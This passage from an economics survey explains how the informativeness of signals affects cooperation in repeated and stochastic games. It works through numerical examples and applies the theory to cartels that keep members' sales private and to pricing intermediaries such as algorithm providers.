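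A fishery that is open or closed each season illustrates why. Each possibility has probability 1/2 whatever the fishers do. In open seasons two fishers play the prisoner's dilemma above, and in closed seasons they earn nothing. They can receive one of two reports about their actions in the season just ended:

- The open-season report arrives only if the next season is open, and reveals the actions with probability 0.9.
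- The closed-season report arrives only if the next season is closed, and always reveals the actions.

The closed-season report is more informative than the open-season report but worse for cooperation. A statistician could turn it into the open-season report by swapping the labels "open" and "closed" and deleting a tenth of the reports. When δ = 0.7 and discounted payoffs are summed without the factor 1 − δ, permanent cooperation is worth 2.17 from the start of an open season but only 1.17 from the start of a closed one. A defection gains 0.5 today. The expected punishment is 0.7 × 0.45 × 2.17 = 0.68 with the open-season report, which is enough to deter defection, but only 0.7 × 0.5 × 1.17 = 0.41 with the closed-season report. Permanent cooperation requires δ of at least 0.62 with the open-season report and 0.73 with the closed-season one.

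Kandori's proof fails here because the new state is a signal that also limits which promises the players can keep. Averaging the old promises can produce one that is credible in an open season but too large for a closed one. Kim instead uses a stricter comparison, ex-post garbling, which requires the better signal to be more informative for each pair of current and next states separately. An improvement of this kind expands the PPE payoff set at every fixed δ. The comparison doesn't rank the two fishery reports, since each is better for one of the two possible next seasons.

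### Signals that arrive rarely

The fishery also suggests that the problem disappears for patient players, because both reports support permanent cooperation once δ exceeds 0.73. Kim and Obara prove a general result of this kind, using a looser comparison called weighted garbling. In a repeated game, p is a weighted garbling of p′ if there are noise φ and nonnegative weights γ(y′) such that

p(y | a) = Σ γ(y′) φ(y | y′) p′(y′ | a), summed over y′, for every action profile a.

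The weights can't depend on the actions. If they all equal 1, this is ordinary garbling. The comparison leaves out any signals with a weight of 0. *Weighted Garbling* (2024) interprets the order as conditional informativeness, meaning that p′ is more informative than p given that some event, which may be rare, has happened.

Suppose the sharp signal arrives in only a fifth of the rounds, chosen at random, and the players otherwise see nothing. Neither this rare signal nor the blunt signal in every round is a garbling of the other. The rare signal separates cooperation from defection less often, but a bad result from it is stronger evidence of defection. The rare signal is better under weighted garbling, because giving its good and bad results a weight of 5 and "nothing" a weight of 0, then applying the same reversal with probability 1/18, reproduces the blunt signal.

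The best payoff with the rare signal is still 0.944, because L is still 10. But the players can punish only a fifth as often, so each punishment must be five times as large, which requires δ of at least 0.855. When δ = 0.8, the blunt signal gives 0.875 and the rare signal supports no cooperation in strongly symmetric equilibrium. When δ = 0.9, the rare signal is better. We therefore can't draw reliable conclusions about a fixed δ from weighted garbling, even in repeated games.

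The size of the punishment stops being a constraint when players are very patient, because a change in continuation payoff counts δ/(1 − δ) times as much as the same change today, and this factor grows without limit as δ approaches 1. Kim and Obara build on a method that uses this fact to describe the limit of the payoff set without reference to δ. For each way of weighting the players' payoffs, the method finds the highest weighted total that signal-dependent rewards can support, provided the rewards don't raise that total after any signal. Multiplying the rewards by the weights γ turns any solution under the less informative structure into a solution under the more informative one, so the highest total can't fall.

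In stochastic games, Kim and Obara apply the same definition to the next state and the signal together. Their theorem requires that the limit set have full dimension, so that players can reward or punish each player separately. It also requires that the starting state not matter in the long run. The table below, based on theirs, shows which kinds of improvement guarantee that the PPE payoff set doesn't shrink.

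| Comparison | Repeated game, fixed δ | Repeated game, δ near 1 | Stochastic game, fixed δ | Stochastic game, δ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ex-post garbling | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Joint garbling | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Weighted garbling | No | Yes | No | Yes |

"Near 1" refers to the limit as δ approaches 1. If the rare signal were only as accurate as the blunt one, the limit sets would be identical, but the rare signal would still require more patience at every δ below 1.

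Kim and Obara call monitoring conditionally perfect if every action profile sometimes produces a signal that no other profile could have produced. As δ approaches 1, such monitoring is as good as seeing every action. For example, an inspector might visit each round of the prisoner's dilemma with probability 1/100 and publish both players' actions. Permanent cooperation is then possible when δ is at least 0.98. Because the inspector makes no mistakes, cooperating players are never punished, and each earns 1.

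For strongly symmetric equilibria in partnership games, Kim and Obara show that the comparison depends on how extreme the signals' likelihood ratios can be, both when everyone works and when nobody does, and not on how often the extreme signals occur. If the most incriminating and the most exonerating signals both become strictly stronger evidence, very patient partners can earn strictly more, provided that their best equilibrium requires effort that they would not make in a single round.

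### News about the next state

Public news can also reduce cooperation when it concerns the future instead of past actions. Kloosterman (2015), in *Public information in Markov games*, studies players who see one another's actions and also receive a public signal about the games they will play later. If payoffs satisfy a curvature condition, more informative signals shrink the set of strongly symmetric subgame-perfect payoffs or leave it unchanged, for every fixed discount factor δ. A stronger condition extends the result to all subgame-perfect payoffs. When the first condition fails, less informative signals can still allow higher payoffs, but only for some values of δ.

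Suppose that players see all past actions and that the stakes of the prisoner's dilemma are either double or zero in each round, with equal probability. In a round with double stakes, a player gains 1 by defecting. If δ = 0.55 and nobody knows the next round's stakes, future cooperation is worth 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, so the players cooperate. If they learn one round ahead that the next round has zero stakes, future cooperation is worth only 0.55²/0.45, or about 0.67, which is too little to deter defection. Learning that the next round has double stakes strengthens their incentive to cooperate, but that incentive was already strong enough.

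This news makes a player's temptation to defect depend on expected future conditions, but it doesn't make defections easier to detect. Kim and Obara note that weighted garbling doesn't rank such signals, because it compares signals by their information about hidden actions, and here the actions are visible. For a cartel, Kandori's theorem therefore covers a better record of past sales but not a better forecast of demand.

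### When better signals add nothing in the limit

The loss in the noisy prisoner's dilemma arises because a bad signal doesn't show who defected. A public signal could instead have three values, "good", "suspect 1" and "suspect 2".

| Actions | Good | Suspect 1 | Suspect 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Only player 1 defects | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Only player 2 defects | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
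| Both defect | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If the players treated both kinds of suspicion as a single "bad" signal, that signal would have probability 0.2 after cooperation and 0.6 after one defection. L would then be 3, and the best strongly symmetric payoff would be only 0.75.

The players can do much better by using the names. After "suspect 1", player 1's continuation payoff falls by x and player 2's rises by x, and the reverse happens after "suspect 2". When both players cooperate, each is named equally often, so the transfers cancel out on average and the joint payoff doesn't fall. Defecting raises a player's probability of being named by 0.4, so the transfer deters defection if δ × 0.4x is at least (1 − δ) × 0.5. When δ = 0.99, x needs to be only about 0.013. As δ approaches 1, the required transfers shrink toward zero and the players can get as close as they like to a payoff of 1 each.

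Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin proved a folk theorem based on this idea in 1994. Levin gives two conditions on the signals:

- Each of a player's actions must lead to a different pattern of signals, which no lottery over the player's other actions could imitate. This must hold whatever the others do.
- For every two players, there must be some action profile at which the signals distinguish one player's deviations from the other's.

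If the set of feasible payoffs also has full dimension, every payoff combination strictly inside that set and above the minmax payoffs is a PPE payoff when δ is close enough to 1. When each player has two actions, the second condition requires at least three signal values, so neither the blunt nor the sharp signal satisfies it. *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Yamamoto, 2009) extends the theorem to stochastic games in which no single player can stop the state from moving around, so today's state has little effect on the distant future.

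Once these conditions hold, more accurate signals can't enlarge the limit set, because it already contains nearly every feasible, individually rational payoff. They can still help players whose δ is well below 1, since smaller transfers are enough when the signal is sharper.

Exact efficiency usually remains impossible. To average exactly 1 each, the players must cooperate in every round after every signal that might occur. The signals would then have no consequences, so each player would defect. Levin's version of this argument assumes that every signal can occur after any actions. The argument doesn't apply to the inspector in the earlier example, because a report of defection never follows cooperation.

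A folk theorem can also hold without the requirement that signals distinguish the players' deviations. *Essays on communication and information in game theory* includes a chapter, written with Takuo Sugaya, that proves one for two players under the first condition alone. The players may be unable to tell directly who deviated, so they coordinate on their actions and then review each other individually. The blunt signal satisfies the first condition, because a change in one player's action always changes the probability of good news. The ceiling of 0.875 therefore comes from combining a two-valued signal with strategies that depend only on public signals, and it does not establish a limit on what a real cartel could achieve in other equilibria.

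## Finding when an extra private signal removes equilibria

A sharper public signal never shrinks the set of PPE payoffs, because the players can always agree to add noise to it. But it can remove equilibria when players also act on private information. A player may then learn from news about the past what the others are about to do, and no agreement can make the player ignore it.

### How a signal splits an information set

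Game theorists call a collection of pasts that a player can't tell apart an information set. For a particular deviation, let G(h) be player i's total gain if the past was h, counting both today's payoff and any later punishment. Player i obeys if every deviation satisfies

Σ P(h | what i knows) G(h) ≤ 0, summed over the pasts in the information set.

The gain from deviating, G, can be positive after some pasts if it is negative enough after others. Suppose G is 4 after one past and −5 after another, and both are equally likely. A player who can't tell them apart loses 0.5 on average by deviating, and so obeys. If a signal lets the player tell them apart, the player deviates after the first and gains 4.

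The same signal may also expose other players' deviations and so reduce the gains from deviating. Whether it helps or hurts overall depends on which effect is larger.

### An example with impatient players

In 2017, Sugaya and Wolitzky published a game in which the players can earn more together when one of them sees less. The stage game below repeats forever with δ = 1/6, so today's payoff has weight 5/6 and all later payoffs together have weight 1/6. Each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

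| Player 2's action | Player 1 plays U | Player 1 plays D | Player 1 plays T | Player 1 plays B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 0, 3 | 0, −3 |
| M | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | 6, −3 | 0, 3 |
| R | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −6, −3 | 0, 3 |

Suppose first that both players see all past actions and a mediator also sends them private recommendations. Their payoffs still can't sum to more than 3, for the following reasons:

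1. UL is the only pair of actions whose payoffs sum to more than 3, so the players would have to play it at least sometimes.
2. Player 1 gains 1 today by playing D instead of U. To offset this, player 1's continuation payoff must be at least 5 higher after U than after D, since 5 × 1/6 = 1 × 5/6. Player 1 can secure 0 by always playing D, so the continuation payoff after U must be at least 5.
3. Player 1 gets 6 from TM and at most 3 from any other pair. If TM follows U with probability p, player 1's continuation payoff is at most 5/6 × [6p + 3(1 − p)] + 1/6 × 6 = 3.5 + 2.5p. This reaches 5 only if p is at least 3/5.
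4. Player 2 has seen U. There must therefore be some occasion on which the mediator recommends M and player 2 expects T with probability at least 3/5. Obeying gives player 2 at most 5/6 × [3/5 × (−3) + 2/5 × 3] + 1/6 × 3 = 0.
5. If player 2 plays L instead, today's part of the payoff is at least 5/6 × [3/5 × 3 + 2/5 × (−3)] = 1/2. Player 2 can secure 0 from then on by choosing between L and M with a fair coin. Player 2 therefore disobeys, and player 1 loses the reward for playing U.

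The mediator can hide its plans from player 2, but it can't hide that player 1 has just played U.

Now let player 2 see only a noisy private signal of U and D, the same one as in the earlier example about realised payoffs: always m after U, and m or r with equal probability after D. The players still see all other actions, and there is no mediator. They follow a two-round cycle:

- In odd rounds, player 1 plays U with probability 1/3 and D with probability 2/3, while player 2 plays L.
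- In even rounds, player 1 plays T after U and B after D, while player 2 plays M after m and R after r.

When player 2 sees m, the probability that player 1 played U is

(1/3) / (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 1/2.

Player 2 therefore thinks that T and B are equally likely. L, M and R all have an expected payoff of 0, so player 2 is willing to play M. After r, player 2 knows that player 1 will play B and gets 3 from R, the highest payoff available. In odd rounds, L is player 2's best reply, and player 1's later play doesn't depend on player 2's action.

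Player 1 gives up 1 by playing U in an odd round but gets 6 instead of 0 in the next. Since the next round counts 1/6 as much, player 1 is willing to choose either U or D. After D, player 2 is equally likely to play M or R, so switching from B to T would give player 1 an average of (6 − 6)/2 = 0, the same as B. If player 1 plays T or B in an odd round, the players choose D and R in the next, so player 1 doesn't gain from this deviation either.

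The payoffs sum to 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 3 = 10/3 in odd rounds and 3 in even rounds. With discounting, the total is 23/7, or about 3.29, of which player 1 gets 2.57 and player 2 gets 0.71. If an extra signal revealed every U to player 2, player 2 would expect T and switch from M to L, earning 3 instead of −3. Player 1 would then have no reason to play U.

The players are often indifferent in this equilibrium, but Sugaya and Wolitzky explain that slightly different payoffs would make every incentive strict. In earlier examples, including those by Mailath and colleagues, noise helped only because the players had no mediator to coordinate their choices. Here, noisy monitoring without a mediator does better than perfect monitoring with one.

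A public signal can have the same effect if players use private strategies. Sugaya and Wolitzky sketch a variant in which L has two versions that player 1 can't tell apart. The meanings of m and r are swapped between the two versions, so both players see the signal but only player 2 knows what it means.

The two-player example depends on severe impatience, since no future reward could persuade player 2 to play M when player 1 is certain to play T. With more players, the problem can arise at higher discount factors. In a five-player example with δ of about 0.62, players 1 and 2 take turns receiving a payoff of 1. Players 3 and 4 each gain on one kind of turn and lose on the other, and would deviate on their losing turns if they could identify them. If they can't, they expect to break even, so they cooperate, which gives player 5 a payoff of 1 in every round. With perfect monitoring, players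 3 and 4 learn too much about the next turn from the last one, and player 5 can't get 1 in every round.

### Why a cartel might keep its sales private

Since Stigler's 1964 paper, most economists have held that transparency helps cartels. If firms can see one another's prices and sales, they notice secret price cuts sooner and punish them more reliably. Knowing more about the market also helps them set better joint prices. Kandori's theorem supports this view for public signals, and some field studies support it too. According to the 2010 US merger guidelines, collusion is easier when rivals can quickly see one another's moves.

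Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, start from cartels that limited what their members learned about one another. Members of a European cartel in isostatic graphite, a material for electrodes and semiconductors, passed a calculator around the table at meetings in Italy. Each firm secretly added its own sales, so everyone saw only the total. The firms were already breaking the law, so they probably didn't hide their individual sales to comply with competition rules.

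In the paper's explanation, information about a rival's market also helps a firm invade that market. In the model, each firm has a home market that it can serve at least as cheaply as any rival. Demand and costs change over time, and the firm with the lowest price in a market makes all the sales there. The cartel earns the most if each firm charges the monopoly price at home and stays out of the other markets.

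A small example with two firms shows the effect. Each firm has one home customer, who buys at most one unit per round and values it at either 10 or 6. The value stays the same from one round to the next with probability 0.9, independently in each market. Supplying a unit costs nothing at home and 4 abroad. Firms set prices before they know the current values, and each learns its own customer's value afterwards. The best home price is 10 if the last value was 10, and 6 if it was 6.

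If firm 1 knows nothing about firm 2's market, it thinks firm 2 is equally likely to charge 10 or 6. Its best deviation is to offer firm 2's customer a price just under 10. It makes the sale if firm 2 charges 10 and the customer's value is still 10, which has probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The profit on a sale is 6, so the expected gain is 2.7.

If firm 1 can see past prices, it can wait until firm 2 has just charged 10. Firm 2 then charges 10 again with probability 0.9, and the customer is still willing to pay that price with probability 0.9. The expected gain rises to 0.9 × 0.9 × 6 = 4.86.

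Firm 2 always notices an entry and responds by holding firm 1's future profits to zero. This threat is weakest when firm 1's own customer has just had a value of 6, because firm 1 then has less home profit to lose. Even then, the threat is strong enough for the firms to divide the market if δ is at least about 0.30 when past prices are private, or about 0.43 when they are visible.

Sugaya and Wolitzky prove the general result under four main conditions:

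- A firm can always tell whether another firm has tried to sell in its home market.
- A firm's own costs and past home demand tell it all it needs to know to set its home price.
- Firms observe one another's costs, so they can punish an entrant as harshly as possible.
- The signal of each price is separate from the signals of other prices, sales and costs.

The first two conditions remove the usual advantages of transparency, which are better detection and better pricing. More precise information then never lowers the discount factor the cartel needs, and under further technical conditions strictly raises it. The proof relies on the gain from the best deviation being a convex function of the firm's beliefs. Better information spreads those beliefs out, so the largest gain from deviating cannot fall.

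If firms may fail to notice an entry, the best level of transparency can lie between secrecy and full disclosure. Sugaya and Wolitzky analyse a two-firm case in which one precision parameter sets both the chance of detecting an entry and the quality of firms' information about foreign demand. When precision is zero, a firm that enters but makes no sale goes unnoticed, so it doesn't risk punishment for a failed attempt. When precision is at its maximum, the firm knows exactly when to enter. In between, the firm risks punishment for an entry that may win no sales, which makes collusion easier to sustain. The best level of precision is lower when demand is more persistent, because old information stays useful to a deviator for longer.

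Privacy can help even when demand and costs never change. In another of the paper's examples, firm 1 must sometimes charge a low price to keep firm 2 out, but will do so only if it can charge a high price in the next round. If firm 2 sees the low price, it knows the next price will be high, so it enters. A mediator can prevent this by telling firm 1 to alternate between low and high prices without telling firm 2 which rounds have high prices. The proof covers only discount factors between 0.148 and 0.149, though Sugaya and Wolitzky say that a more complicated equilibrium would widen the range. If firm 1's market is 100 times larger, the result also holds with a discount factor of 0.142 for firm 1 and 0.949 for firm 2.

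### The cartels behind the theory

The clearest match is a cartel in copper plumbing tubes that operated in Europe from 1988 to 2001. Its members protected their home markets, and a leading firm in each country decided on price changes. Until at least 1995, tubes needed a separate certification label for each country, which made foreign sales easier to spot. In the early years, the producers gave one person their sales figures for each country, and he compiled them in a spreadsheet. From 1998, the cartel used a more sophisticated system but shared less detail, because a statistical bureau collected the figures and returned only totals.

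Plasterboard producers similarly reported to an independent consultant, who gave them only the aggregate. The only two producers of pharmaceutical-grade methylglucamine agreed to leave each other's customers alone and never exchanged sales data systematically. One of them, Merck, believed it had half the world market when it had about 65%.

These cases are consistent with the theory but don't test it. Of four cartels that relied heavily on hiding firm-level data, three also divided the market along home-market lines, compared with 10 of 20 other cartels. The difference is not statistically significant, and classifying the cartels involves judgement. Firms may also have reported more honestly because their rivals couldn't see the individual figures. Sugaya and Wolitzky acknowledge this possibility but point out that their explanation applies even when a cartel can audit its members' books.

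*The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2024) studies a bidding ring that hid a current action instead of past ones. When the ring feared defection, it kept the planned winning bid secret from the members who had agreed to lose. A member who knows that the winner will bid 100 is sure to win the contract by bidding 99, but the same bid will probably lose if the winner's bid could be anything from 90 to 100.

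The theory matters for competition law because accused firms sometimes argue that they shared too little information to have colluded. Dizikes (2018), in *Study offers new view of how cartels work*, reports Wolitzky's reply that collusion may not require extensive sharing. The OECD's *Information sharing in competition policy* (2026) describes a balance between permissive rules, which may help cartels, and strict rules, which may discourage legitimate cooperation. In the home-market model, a strict rule could also help a cartel by denying its members the information they would need to cheat.

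### When the hidden information is about demand

An intermediary can also support collusion by hiding facts about the market while leaving all past prices visible. In *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) consider n firms that sell the same product. An intermediary, such as the provider of a pricing algorithm, sees demand before each round and sends every firm the same message.

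Suppose the firms jointly earn Π today and expect V per round afterwards. A firm that keeps to the agreed price gets (1/n)[(1 − δ)Π + δV]. A firm that charges slightly less takes almost all of Π today but earns nothing later. The firms therefore keep to the price only if

Π ≤ δV / [(1 − δ)(n − 1)].

When demand is independent from round to round, a boom raises the profit available today but not V. Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner showed in 1986 that firms that see a boom may therefore have to price below the monopoly level, because at the monopoly price each firm would gain too much by undercutting the others. An intermediary can avoid this by sending the same message for both strong and weaker demand.

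The two-state case in *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing* (Wang and Ye, 2026) makes this easy to calculate. Two firms with no costs face demand of either 10 − p or 6 − p, with equal probability. The monopoly prices are 5 and 3, with profits of 25 and 9. If δ = 0.55, the joint profit in any round can't exceed 1.22V.

| What the firms learn | Price when demand is weak | Price when demand is strong | Average joint profit | Average consumer surplus |
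|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 16 | 10 |
| The true state | 3 | 1.71 | 11.57 | 19.45 |
| The best mixture | 3 or 4.49 | 4.49 | 16.49 | 9.27 |

With full disclosure, the firms have to cut the price to 1.71 when demand is strong. Under the best mixture, the intermediary always reports strong demand as strong but also reports weak demand as strong about 34% of the time. After a "strong" message, the firms expect demand of 8.98 − p and charge 4.49. Their joint profit is then 20.15, the most they can earn without tempting one of them to undercut.

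With a continuous range of demand states, the best rule is upper censorship. The intermediary reveals the exact state if it is below a cutoff, and otherwise reveals only that the state is above the cutoff. It sets the cutoff so that the monopoly profit for the average hidden state just meets the limit on Π. It reveals weak demand because firms earn more when they can match the price to demand, and they aren't tempted to cheat when demand is weak.

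Under this rule, prices move with demand in downturns but stay at one high level once demand passes the cutoff. Just above the cutoff, this price is higher than a fully informed monopolist would charge. The cartel accepts the lost profit in those states because hiding them lets it keep the price high in stronger booms. If costs vary instead of demand, the intermediary reveals high costs and hides low ones, since undercutting is most tempting when costs are low.

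Consumers pay at least as much in every demand state as they would under full disclosure. With linear demand of uncertain strength, a more accurate algorithm also lowers consumer surplus. Earlier models predicted better outcomes for consumers because they assumed that the algorithm would disclose all its information to firms, which could trigger price cuts in booms. If costs are uncertain instead, greater accuracy can benefit consumers, because it brings prices closer to what a better-informed monopolist would charge.

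The paper's main real-world case is RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US Department of Justice sued the company in 2024. RealPage withholds competitors' detailed data from its clients, although its stated reason is to reduce antitrust risk. Sugaya and Wolitzky find a closer parallel in the bidding ring studied by Kawai and colleagues. For the ring's largest project, its director collected the detailed plans from the invited bidders to make it harder for potential defectors to estimate the costs.

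If firms sell different versions of a product and demand is linear, the intermediary should reveal everything instead of using upper censorship. The theory covers only public messages, and private ones could support higher profits.

The theory may not describe how pricing algorithms behave either. Wang and Ye simulated firms that use Q-learning, a method that finds profitable prices by trial and error. Upper censorship produced higher profits than full disclosure, as the theory predicts. But full disclosure produced lower profits than no disclosure when δ was high and higher profits when δ was low, the reverse of the prediction. In the two-state example, the theory favours no disclosure when δ is below about 0.59 and full disclosure when it is above.

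### Signs that more information will hurt

An analyst can predict a new signal's effect by finding the moment when a player who sees it would gain most by deviating. If the existing punishment exceeds that gain, the signal won't break the agreement. In the home-market example with δ = 0.5, a firm that enters its rival's market loses future profits worth at least 6.5, while seeing past prices raises its gain to only 4.86, so the cartel can safely share its prices. With δ = 0.35, the loss can be as low as 3.46. That exceeds the 2.7 a firm would gain without seeing past prices but not the 4.86 it would gain after seeing them, so sharing prices would break the cartel.

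Without a full model, the following features suggest that more information will hurt cooperation:

- **Temptation varies between rounds.** Players may take turns, or their prices may follow demand. If every round is equally tempting, a signal can't help a deviator choose a better moment.
- **The past helps to predict the next round.** In the home-market example, past prices would be useless to an entrant if customers' values were independent from round to round.
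- **Players can already detect deviations.** If they can't, the signal may deter more cheating than it encourages.
- **Players don't need the signal to choose their own actions well.** Hiding foreign sales costs a cartel little if they don't affect the best home price, but much more if they do.
- **Players are impatient, or there are more than two of them.** With two players, moderate patience is enough to ensure that perfect monitoring with a mediator does at least as well as any noisier monitoring, but this guarantee fails in the five-player example.

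## Bounding what any monitoring structure can achieve

An analyst who doesn't know which signals the players have can still look for the best payoffs that any signals could support. Makris and Renou solve this problem for games with a fixed number of stages, where an omniscient mediator can reproduce every expansion. In a game with no fixed end, the number of possible histories grows without limit, so the analyst can't list every plan and solve one linear program. The analyst instead needs a bound that holds for every monitoring structure at a given δ and can be computed one round at a time.

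### A mediator who sees everything and players who see nothing

Universal monitoring is the infinite-horizon version of the omniscient mediator. The mediator sees every action, while each player sees only their own actions and the private messages they receive.

Under universal monitoring, the mediator can imitate any other monitoring structure, just as it can imitate an expansion. To imitate a structure p, it draws signals from p(y | a) after each round and sends each player their own part, so every equilibrium under p is also an equilibrium under universal monitoring. The highest equilibrium payoffs under universal monitoring are therefore an upper bound on those under any monitoring structure.

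This bound is hard to compute directly. The method for public signals works because all players know which equilibrium they will play from the next round onwards. Under universal monitoring, each player has a different private record and may not know what the others will do next, so the game doesn't start afresh after each round.

In 2017, Sugaya and Wolitzky found a way around this problem for two players. They replaced universal monitoring with mediated perfect monitoring, in which everyone sees all past actions and a mediator also sends private recommendations. If both players have obeyed, they can infer the mediator's past recommendations from the actions they saw. The players therefore agree on what has happened, and the analyst can again study the game one round at a time.

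The replacement isn't always valid, because players who see all past actions may know too much to cooperate, as the example with δ = 1/6 showed. Sugaya and Wolitzky therefore looked for a condition that rules out such cases.

### A condition on patience

Let mᵢ be player i's correlated minmax payoff, and let dᵢ be the most that i could ever gain today by disobeying a recommendation, whatever the mediator had recommended to the players. Suppose that a player who disobeys gets mᵢ from the next round onwards. The player then obeys every possible recommendation if obedience leads to a continuation payoff of at least

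kᵢ = mᵢ + dᵢ(1 − δ)/δ.

The condition is that some feasible combination of payoffs gives every player more than kᵢ. It holds when δ is greater than

δ* = min over v of max over i of dᵢ / (dᵢ + vᵢ − mᵢ),

where v ranges over the feasible payoff combinations. In words, the analyst looks for the combination that makes the most tempted player as easy as possible to deter.

Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that if there are two players and δ > δ*, then for any nonnegative weights on their payoffs, no private monitoring structure can achieve a higher weighted sum than the highest that mediated perfect monitoring can reach or approach.

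The proof starts with an equilibrium under universal monitoring and reveals the past recommendations to both players. This could tempt a player to deviate only if that player's continuation payoff is below kᵢ. When the payoffs are efficient and δ > δ*, at most one of the two players can have a payoff that low, because a low payoff for one means a high payoff for the other. Suppose it is player 2. The mediator can then base its new recommendations only on what it previously told player 2. Player 2 already knew this, so the revelation doesn't help player 2 plan a deviation. Player 1 learns something new but expects too high a payoff to risk losing it.

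One difficulty is that the tempted player might be player 2 now and player 1 later. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that efficient equilibria never need this switch. The mediator can promise player 2 a fairly good future in more cases instead of an extremely good future in a few.

The condition fails by a wide margin in the game with δ = 1/6. Player 1 could gain as much as 7 by disobeying (switching from U to T when player 2 plays M), and player 2 could gain 6. Both minmax payoffs are 0. Sugaya and Wolitzky state that the condition requires δ to be at least 19/25, or 0.76. The payoffs in their table imply a slightly higher cutoff of 59/77, or about 0.766, where the best compromise gives player 1 about 2.14 and player 2 about 1.83. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so we can't use it to find the δ between 1/6 and 0.766 at which noisy monitoring loses its advantage.

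The theorem also compares perfect monitoring with every other monitoring structure, but does not compare those other structures with each other. Sugaya and Wolitzky leave open whether moderately patient players benefit from every improvement in monitoring or only from a move to perfect monitoring.

### Punishing without telling the punisher

The theorem requires the mediator to be able to hold a deviator to the minmax payoff. This is a strong condition, since punishing someone forever may also hurt the punisher. Sugaya and Wolitzky solve this problem by keeping the punisher from knowing that a deviation has occurred.

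In their pricing example, two firms each choose a price-war price (W), a low price (L), a medium price (M) or a high price (H). The game is symmetric, so the table gives only one firm's profit for each combination of its own price and its rival's.

| Own price | Rival charges W | Rival charges L | Rival charges M | Rival charges H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 15 | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| L | 25 | 40 | 60 | 90 |
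| M | 15 | 35 | 55 | 85 |
| H | 0 | 15 | 35 | 65 |

L is always the most profitable price in a single round. The harshest punishment for firm 1 is for firm 2 to charge W, which limits firm 1 to 25. But W earns firm 2 only 30 against L, although it could earn 40 by charging L. If δ = 1/2 and firm 2 knew that it was in a permanent price war, it would switch to L, because doing so would gain it 10 today and at worst reduce its profit from 30 to 25 in every later round.

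Now suppose the mediator recommends H to both firms with probability 0.99, and with probability 0.01 recommends one of the other 15 pairs of prices, all equally likely. Each firm still earns about 64.8 on average instead of 65.

If firm 1 ignores its recommendation and charges L, firm 2 sees the price but doesn't know whether the mediator recommended it. When the mediator then tells firm 2 to charge W, firm 2 takes this for another random draw and expects high prices to return soon. Refusing would risk a future worth about 64.8 per round, so firm 2 obeys. The mediator keeps recommending W to firm 2 in almost every later round, which holds firm 1's payoff close to 25.

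Firm 2 never infers that firm 1 has deviated, however long the price war lasts. In equilibrium, a deviation has probability zero, while any run of random recommendations has positive probability, so a player who uses Bayes' rule always attributes the price war to random recommendations. A real firm would presumably become suspicious after fifty rounds. The argument also depends on the recommendations being private, because if the mediator announced them publicly, firm 2 would see that firm 1 had disobeyed.

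Ewerhart and Zeng (2026), in *Mediated subgame perfect equilibrium*, study a mediator whose private messages and internal records all become public at the end of every round. To find which payoffs this mediator can implement, they replace the usual punishment payoff with an "effective" correlated minmax value, which can be computed by linear programming. The resulting conditions match the standard ones when there are two sufficiently patient players, but in general they are strictly more permissive.

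Sugaya and Wolitzky treat the mediator purely as a technical device, but some real cartels have one. *Mediated Collusion* (Ortner, Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2024) models intermediaries who recommend bids to members of a bidding ring and penalise those who disobey. The ring's highest possible profit rises when the auctioneer discloses more information about the bids, and when the maximum penalty is larger.

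### Computing the two-player bound

Because deviators always get the minmax payoff, the analyst only has to track what happens when everyone obeys. This gives a simpler version of the operator B used for public signals. Sugaya and Wolitzky call this simpler version the minmax-threat operator, B̃.

Let V be a set of payoff combinations that the mediator may promise to obedient players. A payoff v belongs to B̃(V) if there are a distribution α of recommended action profiles and a promise γ(a) in V for every profile a, such that

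v = E[(1 − δ)u(a) + δγ(a)],

and, for every player i, recommended action aᵢ and alternative aᵢ′,

E[(1 − δ)uᵢ(a) + δγᵢ(a) | aᵢ] ≥ E[(1 − δ)uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) | aᵢ] + δmᵢ.

The left side of the inequality is the payoff from obeying, given the recommendation, and the right side is the payoff from deviating. If δ > δ*, applying B̃ repeatedly to the set of all feasible payoffs gives the payoffs of mediated perfect monitoring. This calculation works for any number of players, but the theorem that the result bounds the payoffs under all other monitoring structures covers only two players.

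In the pricing game, the largest gain from disobeying is 25, which a firm earns by switching from H to L. The best symmetric profit is 65, so δ* = 25/(25 + 65 − 25) = 5/13, or about 0.385. When δ = 1/2, kᵢ = 25 + 25 = 50, so a firm that expects at least 50 from the next round will obey any recommendation.

We can now find the most that firm 1 could earn under any monitoring when δ = 1/2. Its best round has firm 1 charging L while firm 2 charges H, for profits of 90 and 15. Firm 2 could gain 25 by also charging L, so the mediator must promise it at least 50 from the next round. The best promise for firm 1 that gives firm 2 this much is (75, 50), which the firms get by choosing MH and HH with equal probability. Firm 1's total is therefore

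½ × 90 + ½ × 75 = 82.5.

If impatience were no obstacle, firm 1 could earn up to 87.5 while firm 2 still got its minmax payoff of 25. Impatience therefore lowers firm 1's maximum payoff by at least 5, and no information from an auditor, trade association or other source can make up the loss.

When δ is below δ*, the same approach sometimes works after the analyst removes actions that no player would ever choose. Charging H costs a firm 25 today whatever its rival does. In return, the firm can gain at most 65 in each later period, the difference between the best profit in the table (90) and the minmax payoff (25). If δ is below 5/18 (about 0.278), this gain is too small to offset the loss, so nobody charges H under any monitoring structure. For δ between 1/4 and 5/18, Sugaya and Wolitzky's theorem therefore applies to the smaller game with only W, L and M. Neither the full game nor the smaller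 one gives a bound for δ between 5/18 and 5/13.

### Whether any signals reach the two-player bound

Sugaya and Wolitzky show that if δ > δ*, the two-player bound is exact in two settings, meaning that a real monitoring structure can reach it.

If signals may depend on the whole history, the recommendations and the list of past actions together form a monitoring structure. The bound is then exact almost by definition, just as a Bayes correlated equilibrium defines the expansion that supports it.

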